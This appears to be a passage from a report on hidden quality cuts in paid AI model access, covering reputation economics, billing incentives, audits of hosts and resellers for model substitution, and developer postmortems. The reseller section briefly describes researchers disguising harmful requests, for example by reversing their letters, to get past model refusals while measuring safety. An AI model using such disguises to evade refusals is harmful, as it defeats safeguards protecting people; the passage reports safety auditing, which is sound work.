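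If competition cuts the margin to $2, the saving stays the same but each lost customer is worth only a tenth as much, so pL must reach about 15% to deter cheating. If the provider would lose half its business when caught, buyers would need a 30% chance of catching it each month. If it would lose only a tenth, even certain discovery wouldn't deter it, because the required probability is over 100%.

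A provider that may not be in business for long also has less to protect. If d falls to 0.9 because the company has roughly a one-in-ten chance of closing each month, the provider with the $20 margin needs a pL of 17% instead of 1.5%. This is a reason to be wary of a reseller that could suddenly lose its access to the developer's service. In Klein and Leffler's analysis, a final date known in advance to everyone removes the incentive to maintain quality. The firm will cheat in the last period, so customers won't pay for quality then. That makes the period before it the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the start. The planned retirement of one model version is less serious, because the provider normally wants the same customers to buy the next version.

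Expected growth makes honest behaviour easier to sustain. If the provider with the $20 margin expects its sales to rise by half a percent a month, the required pL drops from 1.5% to about 0.8%. The AI market has grown much faster than half a percent a month, although no provider can count on keeping its share.

The size of L depends on whose reputation suffers. In Klein and Leffler's account, money that a firm has spent on advertising or a well-known brand acts as collateral, because that spending loses its value if customers leave. A large cloud company that also sells storage and databases risks more than its model sales, because disappointed customers may take their other business away too. A buyer who gets poor answers from a small host of DeepSeek may conclude that DeepSeek is a poor model, which damages the developer's reputation rather than the host's.

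Manufacturers have long had difficulty stopping sellers from cutting the quality of their products. Klein and Leffler cite the brewer Coors, whose unpasteurised beer had to stay cold until it reached the customer. Coors appears to have given wholesalers exclusive territories and set minimum retail prices so that sellers earned enough to make careful refrigeration worthwhile. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to run largely gives up this kind of control over sellers.

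In Klein and Leffler's theory, customers treat a very low price as a warning. They know what good quality costs, and they refuse to buy from a firm whose price leaves it too little profit to lose if it is caught cutting quality. But buyers of model access seldom know a host's costs. A host may be cheap because it cuts precision or because its engineers write better kernels, and an expensive host may only be running its chips badly.

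### Paying by the token or by the month

Both kinds of customer give a provider reason to make each token cheaper to produce, but one kind gives it reason to produce more tokens and the other to produce fewer.

Suppose that a provider charges API customers $50 per million output tokens, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, and that serving them costs $30. The cost is an assumption, since providers don't publish theirs. The same provider sells a $20 monthly subscription. A customer asks 100 questions a month, and the model uses either 10,000 output tokens on each, most of them for reasoning, or 2,000. Leaving input tokens aside, the month looks like this:

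| | 10,000 tokens per question | 2,000 tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving the customer | $30 | $6 |
| API revenue | $50 | $10 |
| API profit | $20 | $4 |
| Subscription revenue | $20 | $20 |
| Subscription profit | −$10 | $14 |

If the model reasons less, the provider loses $16 on the API customer and gains $24 on the subscriber. Lower reasoning effort, shorter answers and dropped history therefore probably occur mainly in subscriptions. A company that bills by the token has more to gain from lower precision or a smaller model, which cut its costs without reducing the bill. These are only tendencies. For example, an API provider whose chips are all busy may also prefer short answers.

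The reputation condition also works differently for the subscriber in the left-hand column. If a customer costs $30 and pays $20, the provider is better off when poor quality drives that customer away. The provider's only remaining reason to offer good service is the risk that the customer will warn others or that an employer will cancel a larger contract. Usage limits reduce the problem by capping what one subscriber can cost. They also let the provider save money by tightening the limits instead of lowering the quality of each answer. Subscribers notice tighter limits much sooner than lower quality.

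Providers that bill by the token can also overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. If a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same answer. Making the provider reveal each token's probability would expose crude versions of this, because a model would hardly ever produce such a split. But the researchers wrote a program that finds splits with more tokens that still look plausible, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running it. They did not accuse any company of doing this.

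They also note that this market differs from the standard theory, in which the party who can't see the work designs the payment scheme to encourage good work. Here the provider sets the scheme, and the buyer can only accept it or go elsewhere.

### Full servers and launch day

The saving s depends on what the provider can do with the chip time it frees. If a host has paid for its chips and some of them are idle, lower precision saves it little more than electricity. Suppose it saves $4 per $100 of sales. With a $20 margin, a pL of 0.2% is enough to remove the host's financial incentive to lower precision.

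The same cut is worth far more when every chip is busy and customers are waiting. Kurtić and colleagues found that a busy server handled 1.87 times as many requests at 8 bits as at 16. For every $100 of sales, the host could then sell another $87 worth at almost no extra cost, which raises the required pL to about 4.4%. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, Darby and Karni made a similar distinction for repairs, expecting experts with spare capacity to sell unnecessary work and experts with too many customers to charge for work they hadn't done.

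A provider with too few chips can respond honestly by raising prices, putting customers in a queue, tightening usage limits or turning new customers away. Customers notice these measures immediately and dislike them, but they may not notice a cut in precision or reasoning, especially if it lasts only for the busiest hours of the day.

The chance of discovery also changes over time. When a developer releases a model, reviewers and benchmark firms test it within days, and many buyers choose based on those results. Fewer people repeat the tests three months later. Suppose a cut has a 20% chance of discovery in the first month and a 2% chance in later months, and discovery would cost half the business. Then pL is 10% at launch and 1% afterwards. For the provider with the $20 margin, cutting pays only when pL is below 1.5%, so it earns more by serving the full model while reviewers are testing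 it and cutting later.

A decline after launch can have a more innocent explanation. Klein and Leffler treat free samples, and quality above what the customer paid for, as investments in a firm's reputation. A developer might run a new model at unusually high effort for a few weeks to win customers, then return to a level it can afford. Buyers would have no grounds for complaint if the developer had announced the first weeks as a promotion, but if it had said nothing, they would take the launch quality as the standard and see the change as degradation.

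### The case that competition keeps providers honest

Defenders of the market can point out that leaving a supplier has never been easier. Many services accept requests in the same format, so a programmer can often switch by changing an address and a model name, and routing services can move traffic between hosts automatically. That makes L large, so a firm should be careful not to give customers a reason to leave.

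Large customers also run their own tests. A company that sends a model millions of requests a month has good reason to regularly rerun a set of questions with known answers. Its business may be worth so much that the provider can't risk failing those tests.

A provider's own staff can also expose a cut. At a large company, engineers have to build it and managers have to approve it. If 40 people know about it and each has a 0.1% chance per month of telling an outsider, the cut has about a 4% chance of coming out in any month, even if no customer notices it. If exposure would lose the provider half its business, pL is 2%, which is enough to deter the provider with the $20 margin. An individual who resells access from a private account has no staff who could expose a cut.

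A provider can often keep much of the saving by selling the cheaper version under its own name. Suppose the standard service sells for $100 and costs $80, while an 8-bit version sells for $90 and costs $50. Selling the 8-bit version openly earns $40, and passing it off as the standard service earns $50. Deception therefore adds only $10, and the required pL falls to about 0.25%. This works for customers who are happy with the cheaper version, but those who insist on the standard one still have to trust that they get it.

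Evidence from car repair, another credence good, gives the argument some support. Rasch and Waibel (2018), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used data from a German automobile association that regularly checks garages' reliability, and found that more intense competition lowered a garage's incentive to defraud customers. In their working paper (2015), they found that garages in critical financial difficulty, or with little concern for their reputation, had more incentive to overcharge. This fits the condition above, where weak future prospects and a small L both make cheating more attractive. However, the study concerns overcharging, and an unnecessary repair differs in many ways from a weaker model.

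Theory is less encouraging when sellers have no reputations to protect. Chiu and Karni modelled two such sellers, competing repair shops that charge the same hourly price. They found no equilibrium without fraud, even though customers could get a second opinion.

Competition makes customers quicker to leave, which raises L, but it also lowers the margin on each customer. Suppose that a market with little competition has an L of 40% and a margin of $20. Buyers then need about a 4% chance of catching a cheat each month. If competition doubles L to 80% but reduces the margin to $2, they need about a 19% chance. The number of rivals therefore matters less than what they compete on. Competition makes the problem worse if customers choose by price among offers with the same name, but if they choose by measured quality, a provider gains by being better and can charge for it.

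Careful buyers do not necessarily protect other buyers. Chiu and Karni cite a field experiment with taxis in Athens, in which drivers took passengers who knew less about the best route on significantly longer detours. They also cite a Swiss study that found a third more operations among the general population than among doctors and their relatives. A provider knows which account each request comes from, so it could cut quality for everyone except the large customers who test, and their tests would find nothing wrong.

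On balance, the argument that competition deters hidden quality cuts is strong for a well-known developer or cloud company that earns a good margin and has thousands of employees. It is much weaker for a small host in a price war, and weakest for an anonymous reseller that can easily substitute a cheaper model.

### When buyers blame the wrong cause

The condition treats p as the chance that buyers find out, which assumes they can tell what caused a bad answer. But users who get one may think they worded the question badly and rewrite it, or may blame the normal randomness of these models, often correctly. In either case they don't complain or leave. If 10% of users notice a decline and nine in ten of them blame themselves or bad luck, only 1% of all users suspect the provider.

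False accusations also weaken the incentive to stay honest. If buyers sometimes punish an honest provider as they would a cheat, honesty protects it less, because it may lose customers anyway. That risk also makes its future business worth less. With a $20 margin, a $30 saving and a loss of half the business on exposure, a 3% chance of catching a cheat is enough to deter cheating if buyers never accuse anyone wrongly. If an honest provider has a 2% chance of being falsely accused each month, the chance of catching a cheat has to be about 8%. Complaints without good evidence can therefore make cheating more attractive, even when some of them are right.

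The condition simplifies in other ways too. It leaves out fines, lawsuits and the fact that some managers care about honesty. Customers who leave in anger sometimes come back, so the loss may not be permanent. If all providers let quality slip together, customers gain nothing by switching and may gradually come to expect less.

Perhaps the largest omission is the provider's choice of how big a cut to make. Switching to a much smaller model saves more than using 8-bit weights but is easier to detect. A provider that weighs the saving against the risk of detection may well make several cuts, each too small for a customer to distinguish from ordinary variation in quality, instead of one large cut.

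## What audits of third-party hosts and resellers have found

Since 2024, researchers have bought answers from dozens of hosts and resellers and compared them with answers from the promised model. Hosts of open-weight models are easier to audit because an auditor can run the published weights as a reference. Resellers mostly sell access to private models, so auditors have to compare one paid service with another.

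### Hosts of open-weight models

In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin carried out the first systematic audit, covering 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold four of Meta's Llama models. They asked each endpoint to continue 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and also gave the two smaller models 20 coding tasks and 20 general requests. They collected about ten answers per prompt and tested statistically whether the answers could have come from Meta's published weights. Hosts commonly run these weights at 32 or 16 bits, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both versions.

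Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. All the endpoints from Azure, DeepInfra, Together and Anyscale passed. Running one set of prompts cost less than a dollar at every endpoint, and running all three sets cost less than two cents at the cheapest one.

Chance can't explain this result. The test had at most a 1% probability of failing an honest endpoint, so 31 honest endpoints would have produced about 0.3 failures on average. The 20 passes are less certain, because an endpoint failed only if it differed from both versions, which made small changes harder to detect.

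Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that alter a model's outputs. Fireworks mentioned reusing stored answers for similar questions, and Together mentioned quantization. Since Together passed every test, its quantization either didn't apply to these endpoints or was too slight for the test to detect. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together. The researchers declared this conflict of interest and did not share the work with any of the audited companies before publication. They released their software and a million model answers so others can check the method.

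Some of the failing endpoints were further from the reference than a different model would have been. On the researchers' scale, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was 0.03 away from the published weights, about the same distance as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity may still have been running the right model, but its answers varied too little for the temperature the researchers had requested. When they asked it to continue a text about a book of film interviews, all three of the Perplexity answers they printed gave the publisher and year as St. Martin's Press, 1988, while the reference copy's answers differed from one another. Using a lower temperature than requested would reduce variation in this way, but other changes could too.

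The audit also doesn't establish how much quality buyers lost. On the coding tasks, endpoints whose answers were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate (R² = 0.39).

Later audits of hosts used more sensitive methods but ran into the same difficulty. *DiFR* (2025) includes a small test of companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, which checks individual tokens against a reference copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged most from the 16-bit reference. DeepInfra had passed an audit in 2024, so either its service had changed or the newer method detected something the older one missed. But a host that runs the published weights at full precision can also diverge for harmless reasons, such as a different chat template (the markers that the software puts around each message before passing it to the model).

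A host can also add hidden text to a prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) checks for this by comparing the number of input tokens an endpoint reports with the number the model's official template produces. Of 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, nine reported a fixed number of extra tokens. A small Llama model had 25, a Mixtral model had 12, two others had 7 and 6, and the remaining five had one each. A short instruction fits into 25 tokens, but a single extra token is more likely to be a stray formatting marker.

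### A software fault that looked like a cost cut

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and many hosts immediately sold access to it. The benchmark firm Artificial Analysis tested each host's version on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, 32 times at high reasoning effort. The programmer Willison (2025) recorded the median scores when they first appeared and again on 20 August in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*.

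| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

The model answered four fewer of 30 problems correctly on Azure than on the best hosts. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft, which owns Azure, explained that Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a program for serving models, that ignored the reasoning effort setting. Every request ran at medium effort, even when the customer had chosen high. After Microsoft installed a fix, the score rose to 93.3%.

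If Azure had lowered the effort on purpose to free up its chips, Artificial Analysis would have measured the same 80%. Either way, customers were getting a hidden cut in quality until the fix.

The innocent explanation is more plausible because a host that charges by the token usually loses money when a model reasons less. But the best evidence for it is Pickup's account and the recovery after the fix, and an outsider running tests would have had neither. Amazon didn't explain its lower score, which fell slightly between the two dates. Groq's score rose to the top level, but Willison doesn't report what had been wrong.

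CompactifAI's very low score is a different case because the company openly sells compressed models. It promised in a press release that they "retain original accuracy" while cutting the cost of running them by 50% to 80%. Its customers therefore knew about the compression but had reason to expect much better results.

Differences between hosts of this model persisted into 2026, though the evidence is weaker. Gao, Wang and Yu compared 19 endpoints and found that six openly labelled with terms such as "Turbo" or "FP8" (an 8-bit format) scored 9 points lower on AIME than the others. This is a much larger drop than 8-bit weights caused in the controlled experiments of Kurtić and colleagues. However, Gao, Wang and Yu's paper gives the largest AIME gap between endpoints as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

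### Resellers of private models

Zhang and colleagues looked for unofficial resellers in the code published with research papers. Two 2024 conferences had accepted 2,113 papers with public code, and the code for 92 of them called a language model through an API. Twenty-one of the 92 used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched other public code for the resellers' addresses and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them, including 116 published in peer-reviewed venues. Fifteen of the services had anonymous operators, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

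From September to December 2025, the researchers tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. They bought access to eight models from each (24 endpoints) and compared them with the developers' own services. They checked each endpoint's identity with a fingerprint test, which compares its answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models and finds the closest match. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but only loosely.

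| Model sold | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning first |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324, a dated release from the same line |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A, E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |
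| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |

Six of the 11 endpoints matched a weaker model than the one advertised, as would be expected if a reseller wanted to save money. Four matched a newer or larger model. A reseller would gain little by secretly replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, so these four matches may be test errors, or the services may have sent requests to whichever model was available.

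Even the most striking match is doubtful. The endpoints at A and E that seemed to be running GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, scored only 2 to 8 points lower on AIME than OpenAI's own GPT-5, which was among the best models of its time at mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, solved only 3.33% of the same problems when Zhang and colleagues tested it. GLM-4-9B therefore almost certainly did not answer the mathematics questions at A and E. Either the fingerprint was wrong or these services sent different requests to different models.

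Service H's apparent replacement of GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B is easier to believe. Accuracy at H collapsed on AIME, where the official GPT-4o-mini solves 14.44% of the problems, about four times as many as Qwen. The two models score almost the same on a test of graduate-level science (44.61% and 42.93%), so a buyer who tried only those questions would not have noticed a swap.

### How far to trust the fingerprints

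Zhang and colleagues checked their methods on six endpoints of their own. Three ran the named model and three secretly ran a substitute, in one case GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5. The fingerprint test flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's statistical test flagged honest endpoints 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of substitutions. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest resale endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average.

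Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), a rival team, measured a much higher false-alarm rate in *KBF*. They applied the same fingerprint method to 16 endpoints that they knew were running the right model, and it flagged five. They then tested five models under six combinations of temperature, added instructions and reference documents, such as a customer support service might use. All 30 setups ran the right model, but the fingerprint method flagged 19 and the statistical test flagged 29. If the fingerprint method's true false-alarm rate is 5 in 16, it would flag about seven or eight of 24 endpoints running the right model.

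Fang and colleagues were promoting their own method and had to adapt the older methods to newer models, which may have made the older ones look worse. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the fingerprint test also correctly identified all eight of the developers' own endpoints. But the 3% rate was measured on plain endpoints, and resellers may add instructions to every request. The rate is probably too low for them, so some of the 11 failures are likely to be false.

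### Large losses at endpoints that passed

The largest losses in quality showed up in benchmark scores, even where the fingerprint test found a match. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly, while the three resellers' versions averaged 36.95%. On a test of legal reasoning, the resellers' versions scored 40 to 43 points below the official service. All three had matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in the fingerprint test, though A's match was loose. Service A's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below Google's on AIME, although it passed the fingerprint test and the statistical test found no difference in its AIME answers.

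Zhang and colleagues suggest that these resellers used the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced, which would leave its style of answering intact. A loss of 47 points on medical questions seems large for that change alone. They also mention that cut-off text and altered prompts could make the right model give poor answers. The three resellers each agreed with the official service on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the medical questions. A shared supplier or shared settings could explain such similar figures, but nobody outside the services can confirm this.

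The researchers also measured safety. They sent the endpoints harmful requests, disguised to get past a model's refusals, and had another model score how harmful the answers were. The resellers scored lower than the official services in some tests and higher in others. When the disguise was to reverse the letters of the request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67, so the resellers looked safer. With another disguise, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 at service A and 0.02 at OpenAI, and on a second set of requests it scored 0.05 and 0.01. The ratios between these scores are large, but all four scores are very low.

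A model may score lower because it is weaker or reasons less and fails to decode a reversed sentence, rather than because it refused more often. An error in either direction is a problem for safety researchers who buy access through a reseller. Someone who measured 0.67 at a reseller and reported it as Gemini's score would have understated the risk of the model that Google's customers use.

Zhang and colleagues do not extend their results from the three services to the other 14, and they treat a fingerprint match as support for substitution rather than proof. They did not contact the resellers, because a warning might have changed how the services behaved. The paper therefore has neither the resellers' account nor any evidence of intent.

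### Later audits of resellers

Three more teams published audits of live resellers in 2026. In the first, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise models from their answers to 55 questions, then sent the questions five times to each of ten resellers. The software recognised GPT-5 in 97% of the answers that came directly from OpenAI. Of the nine resellers that offered GPT-5, five scored between 89% and 97%, and the other four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. A reseller that sends only some requests to the promised model would get an intermediate share like these, but so might one that sends it every request with altered settings.

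Lin and colleagues also tested whether resellers pass on a whole conversation. They gave the model a few facts early in a 25-turn conversation, changed one halfway through, and checked its recall three times. Over five conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed all 15 checks. One reseller's version passed six, which would be consistent with either a weaker model or a service that drops old messages to cut input costs. The researchers found no mention of such practices in the resellers' public documents. Eight of the ten resellers billed GPT-4o correctly for the tokens they reported, but one overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%.

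Fang and colleagues tested resellers with questions about obscure facts that a model answers the same way every time, rightly or wrongly. A reseller's endpoint fails if its answers differ from the model's too often. Seven of 28 endpoints on six platforms failed, two of them narrowly. At the test's 5% level, chance would produce one or two failures at most. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, while GPT-5.4 passed on all six platforms. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most expensive model in the audit, so resellers would save the most by replacing it with a cheaper one.

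In the largest of these audits so far, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked 25 questions per model, five times each, choosing questions that the official models nearly always get right and cheaper models often get wrong. Nine resellers differed from the official service on at least one model. The two worst answered about 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with at least 99% for Anthropic's own service.

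They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of reseller and model. Nine combinations failed both times, five only the first time and two only the second. Three of the five that recovered had been only slightly below the official score, so they may not have changed. But one reseller of GPT-6 Astra, which had matched OpenAI's score in the first round, was 25 points below it in the second. Some of its answers claimed that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet, while other answers to the same question were correct. That would make sense if some of its traffic had started going to an older model.

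### Is a low price a warning?

In Klein and Leffler's theory, customers distrust a seller whose price leaves too little profit to deter it from cheating. The audits give this some support. In Wu and colleagues' first round, seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the developer failed, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

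Fang and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison, using seven platforms that sold the same Claude models at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed on five platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cheaper version failed on two platforms and the more expensive version on one.

Zhang and colleagues, in contrast, found no relationship between price and lost accuracy, and concluded that a high price doesn't protect buyers. With only 24 endpoints, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, but their individual examples support the conclusion. Service A charged the official price for the GPT-5 endpoint that failed the identity check, and about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Full-price endpoints are therefore worth testing as well as discounted ones.

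### Hidden instructions as a rival explanation

Much of the evidence against resellers has a possible explanation other than a cheaper model. Five of the resellers in Wu and colleagues' audit reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Three of them counted about 4,400 tokens for a question that OpenAI counted as 36. These resellers may have added a long hidden instruction to every request, or inflated the count. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that reseller had charged them for the extra tokens.

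The largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens, was at a reseller of Claude Opus 5 whose answers mentioned switched-off tools, as if the request had passed through a coding assistant. Such a reseller might be running the model it advertises, but with instructions that make it worse at work other than coding. In an early trial, Opus answered 6 of 40 questions correctly, then 20 of 40 after the researchers removed an instruction about refusing. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that small changes to a model's settings can make it fail an identity test. They conclude that testing the answers alone can't distinguish a substitute model from a hidden instruction, an added search tool or some other change.

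If hidden instructions cut an endpoint's correct answers by more than half, the buyer is as badly off as with a substitute model. But accusing a seller of supplying a fake model requires evidence that rules out other causes, such as hidden instructions.

The tests also miss some substitutions. Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with those of cheaper models to see which mixtures their method would detect. It flagged the mixture every time when Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a quarter of the answers, but in only 4% of simulations when GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-6 Astra for a quarter of them. At OpenAI's list prices, Luna costs a hundredth as much as Astra, so a reseller could cut its costs by almost 25% this way and very probably pass the test.

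### Comparing the evidence for hosts and resellers

The evidence that some hosts serve altered models is strong because auditors can compare a host's output with that of a fixed set of published weights. They can run those weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits and see which version an endpoint resembles, as *DiFR* does. Some of the more sensitive tests, including the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), work only with a copy of the weights. Auditors have also published the names of hosts, so a company can respond and others can repeat the test. The evidence of harm remains weak. Most hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored at or near the top, and the one host known to have explained a low score blamed outdated software.

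The gaps in quality are much larger with resellers, but auditors know less about their causes. Auditors compare resellers with the developer's own service, which also varies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored between 95.2% and 99.2% across Wu and colleagues' test rounds, enough variation to obscure small differences but not a gap of 58 points. Lin, Fang and Wu and their respective colleagues all withheld the resellers' names, so outsiders can't repeat their tests on the same services. None of the four teams chose its resellers at random, so their failure rates, which range from a quarter of endpoints to nearly half, don't measure how common the problem is across the market.

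Four teams using different questions and methods all found resellers whose answers differed greatly from those of the official service. Rounding errors and false alarms can't account for differences this large. Many buyers are therefore very likely getting worse answers from resellers than they would from the developer, and some resellers are probably substituting cheaper models. Nobody has yet proved a particular substitution, which would require the reseller's records of where it sent the requests.

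## What is known about developers serving their own models

Outsiders have no reference copy of GPT-6, Claude or Gemini, so they can only compare each service with its own past. Often nobody saved the old answers, and a lower score can come from the test, the settings or the software around the model. Most of what outsiders know about the causes therefore comes from the companies.

Comparisons with the past are also easy to misread. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that every number in the test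 was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", so neither could do the task. The June version's code failed largely because the model put formatting marks around it. The study found a change in behaviour, which can break a customer's software, but didn't establish that the model had lost an ability.

### Faults in the summer of 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. Users immediately complained that GPT-5 was worse than the models it replaced. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the router had been broken for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He promised to adjust how the router chose between models and to make it clearer which model was answering. OpenAI had announced the router,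 but users couldn't tell which model had answered a particular question, and outsiders still don't know how many questions went to the wrong one. If the broken router sent hard questions to the fast model, it saved OpenAI money.

Complaints about Claude began in the same month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes them to three bugs. From 5 August, one bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

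Even a low error rate can affect many users. If each message has a 0.8% chance of being sent to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of being affected. In this case the harm was also uneven, because a conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there. Some users repeatedly got poor responses while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports contradicted each other.

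The other two bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other affected the ranking of possible next tokens. Anthropic used a fast approximate ranking that could leave out the most probable token for certain batch sizes. Because batch size varies with demand, the quality of answers could also have varied with demand, without anyone intending it.

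Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Willison (2025) quotes a similar denial from the company's status page and notes that earlier bugs had affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's postmortem is unusually detailed, and the stray foreign characters it describes match what users could see for themselves. But outsiders can't check its percentages or rule out further causes, and Anthropic didn't say how much worse the affected answers were.

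Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs even though it has the reference model. Its tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others, misrouting 16% of requests would lower average accuracy by 3.2 points, and misrouting 0.8% would lower it by 0.16 points. A 500-question test on which the model normally scores 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the larger drop could be due to chance.

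Customers had one partial substitute for a reference copy, which was to compare the same model across sellers. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anyone who sent the same questions to Anthropic and to Google on 31 August would have been comparing a faulty service with an almost unaffected one. This method works only when a fault is confined to one seller, so it can't reveal a change that the developer makes everywhere.

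### An investigation that found no main cause

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, increased around the release of a new model for it on 15 September 2025. OpenAI saw no sign of a problem in its usage data but assigned a team to investigate full-time. The team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), says it found several small problems and no large one.

Some older chips did slightly worse in tests, so OpenAI stopped using them. A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary. Accuracy fell as the number of summaries in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used them. Customers were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, which did better with simpler setups in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI ruled out other possible causes, including two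 months of changes to the hidden instructions.

It missed at least one bug. According to johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security step that ran whenever Codex started on a user's computer had been causing trouble since a release on 1 October. johnzfitch reported the cause, with benchmarks, in January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it that month. The bug arrived two weeks after the new model, so it can't explain the earliest complaints. An outsider could find it because OpenAI publishes the code that runs on customers' machines, but customers can't inspect the software on OpenAI's servers.

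### Claude Code in spring 2026

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that by April 2026 many heavy users of Claude Code were saying it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complicated work. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, none of which affected the API.

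| Change | In force | Stated reason | Effect according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Waits so long that the program seemed frozen | Slightly lower intelligence in internal tests |
| Older reasoning deleted from the conversation | 26 March to 10 April | Faster return to idle sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
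| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | The new Opus 4.7 wrote too much | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic lowered the default effort on purpose, after its tests found that medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. It explained the change to users in a dialog inside the program. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, called the new setting a sweet spot on the "intelligence-latency/cost curve" in a reply on the forum Hacker News. He had also posted about the setting on X on 6 March, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*.

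One programmer who replied to Cherny had learned of the change only after the quality of the work "nosedived", and had lost about a day repairing the damage. Anthropic later added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium until the company restored the old default. In mid-April, Nolan reported that Pro subscribers couldn't change the setting at all in the desktop version of Claude or in Cowork, a related product.

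In the same postmortem, Anthropic says, "We never intentionally degrade our models." This is true if "models" means the weights, which stayed the same. But subscribers pay for answers, and Anthropic had deliberately chosen a setting that it expected to make them slightly worse in exchange for speed. Anthropic disclosed this trade-off in the dialog, so it was not hidden from users who read it, but the practical effect on users who never saw the dialog was the same as that of a secret cut. Anthropic now calls the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

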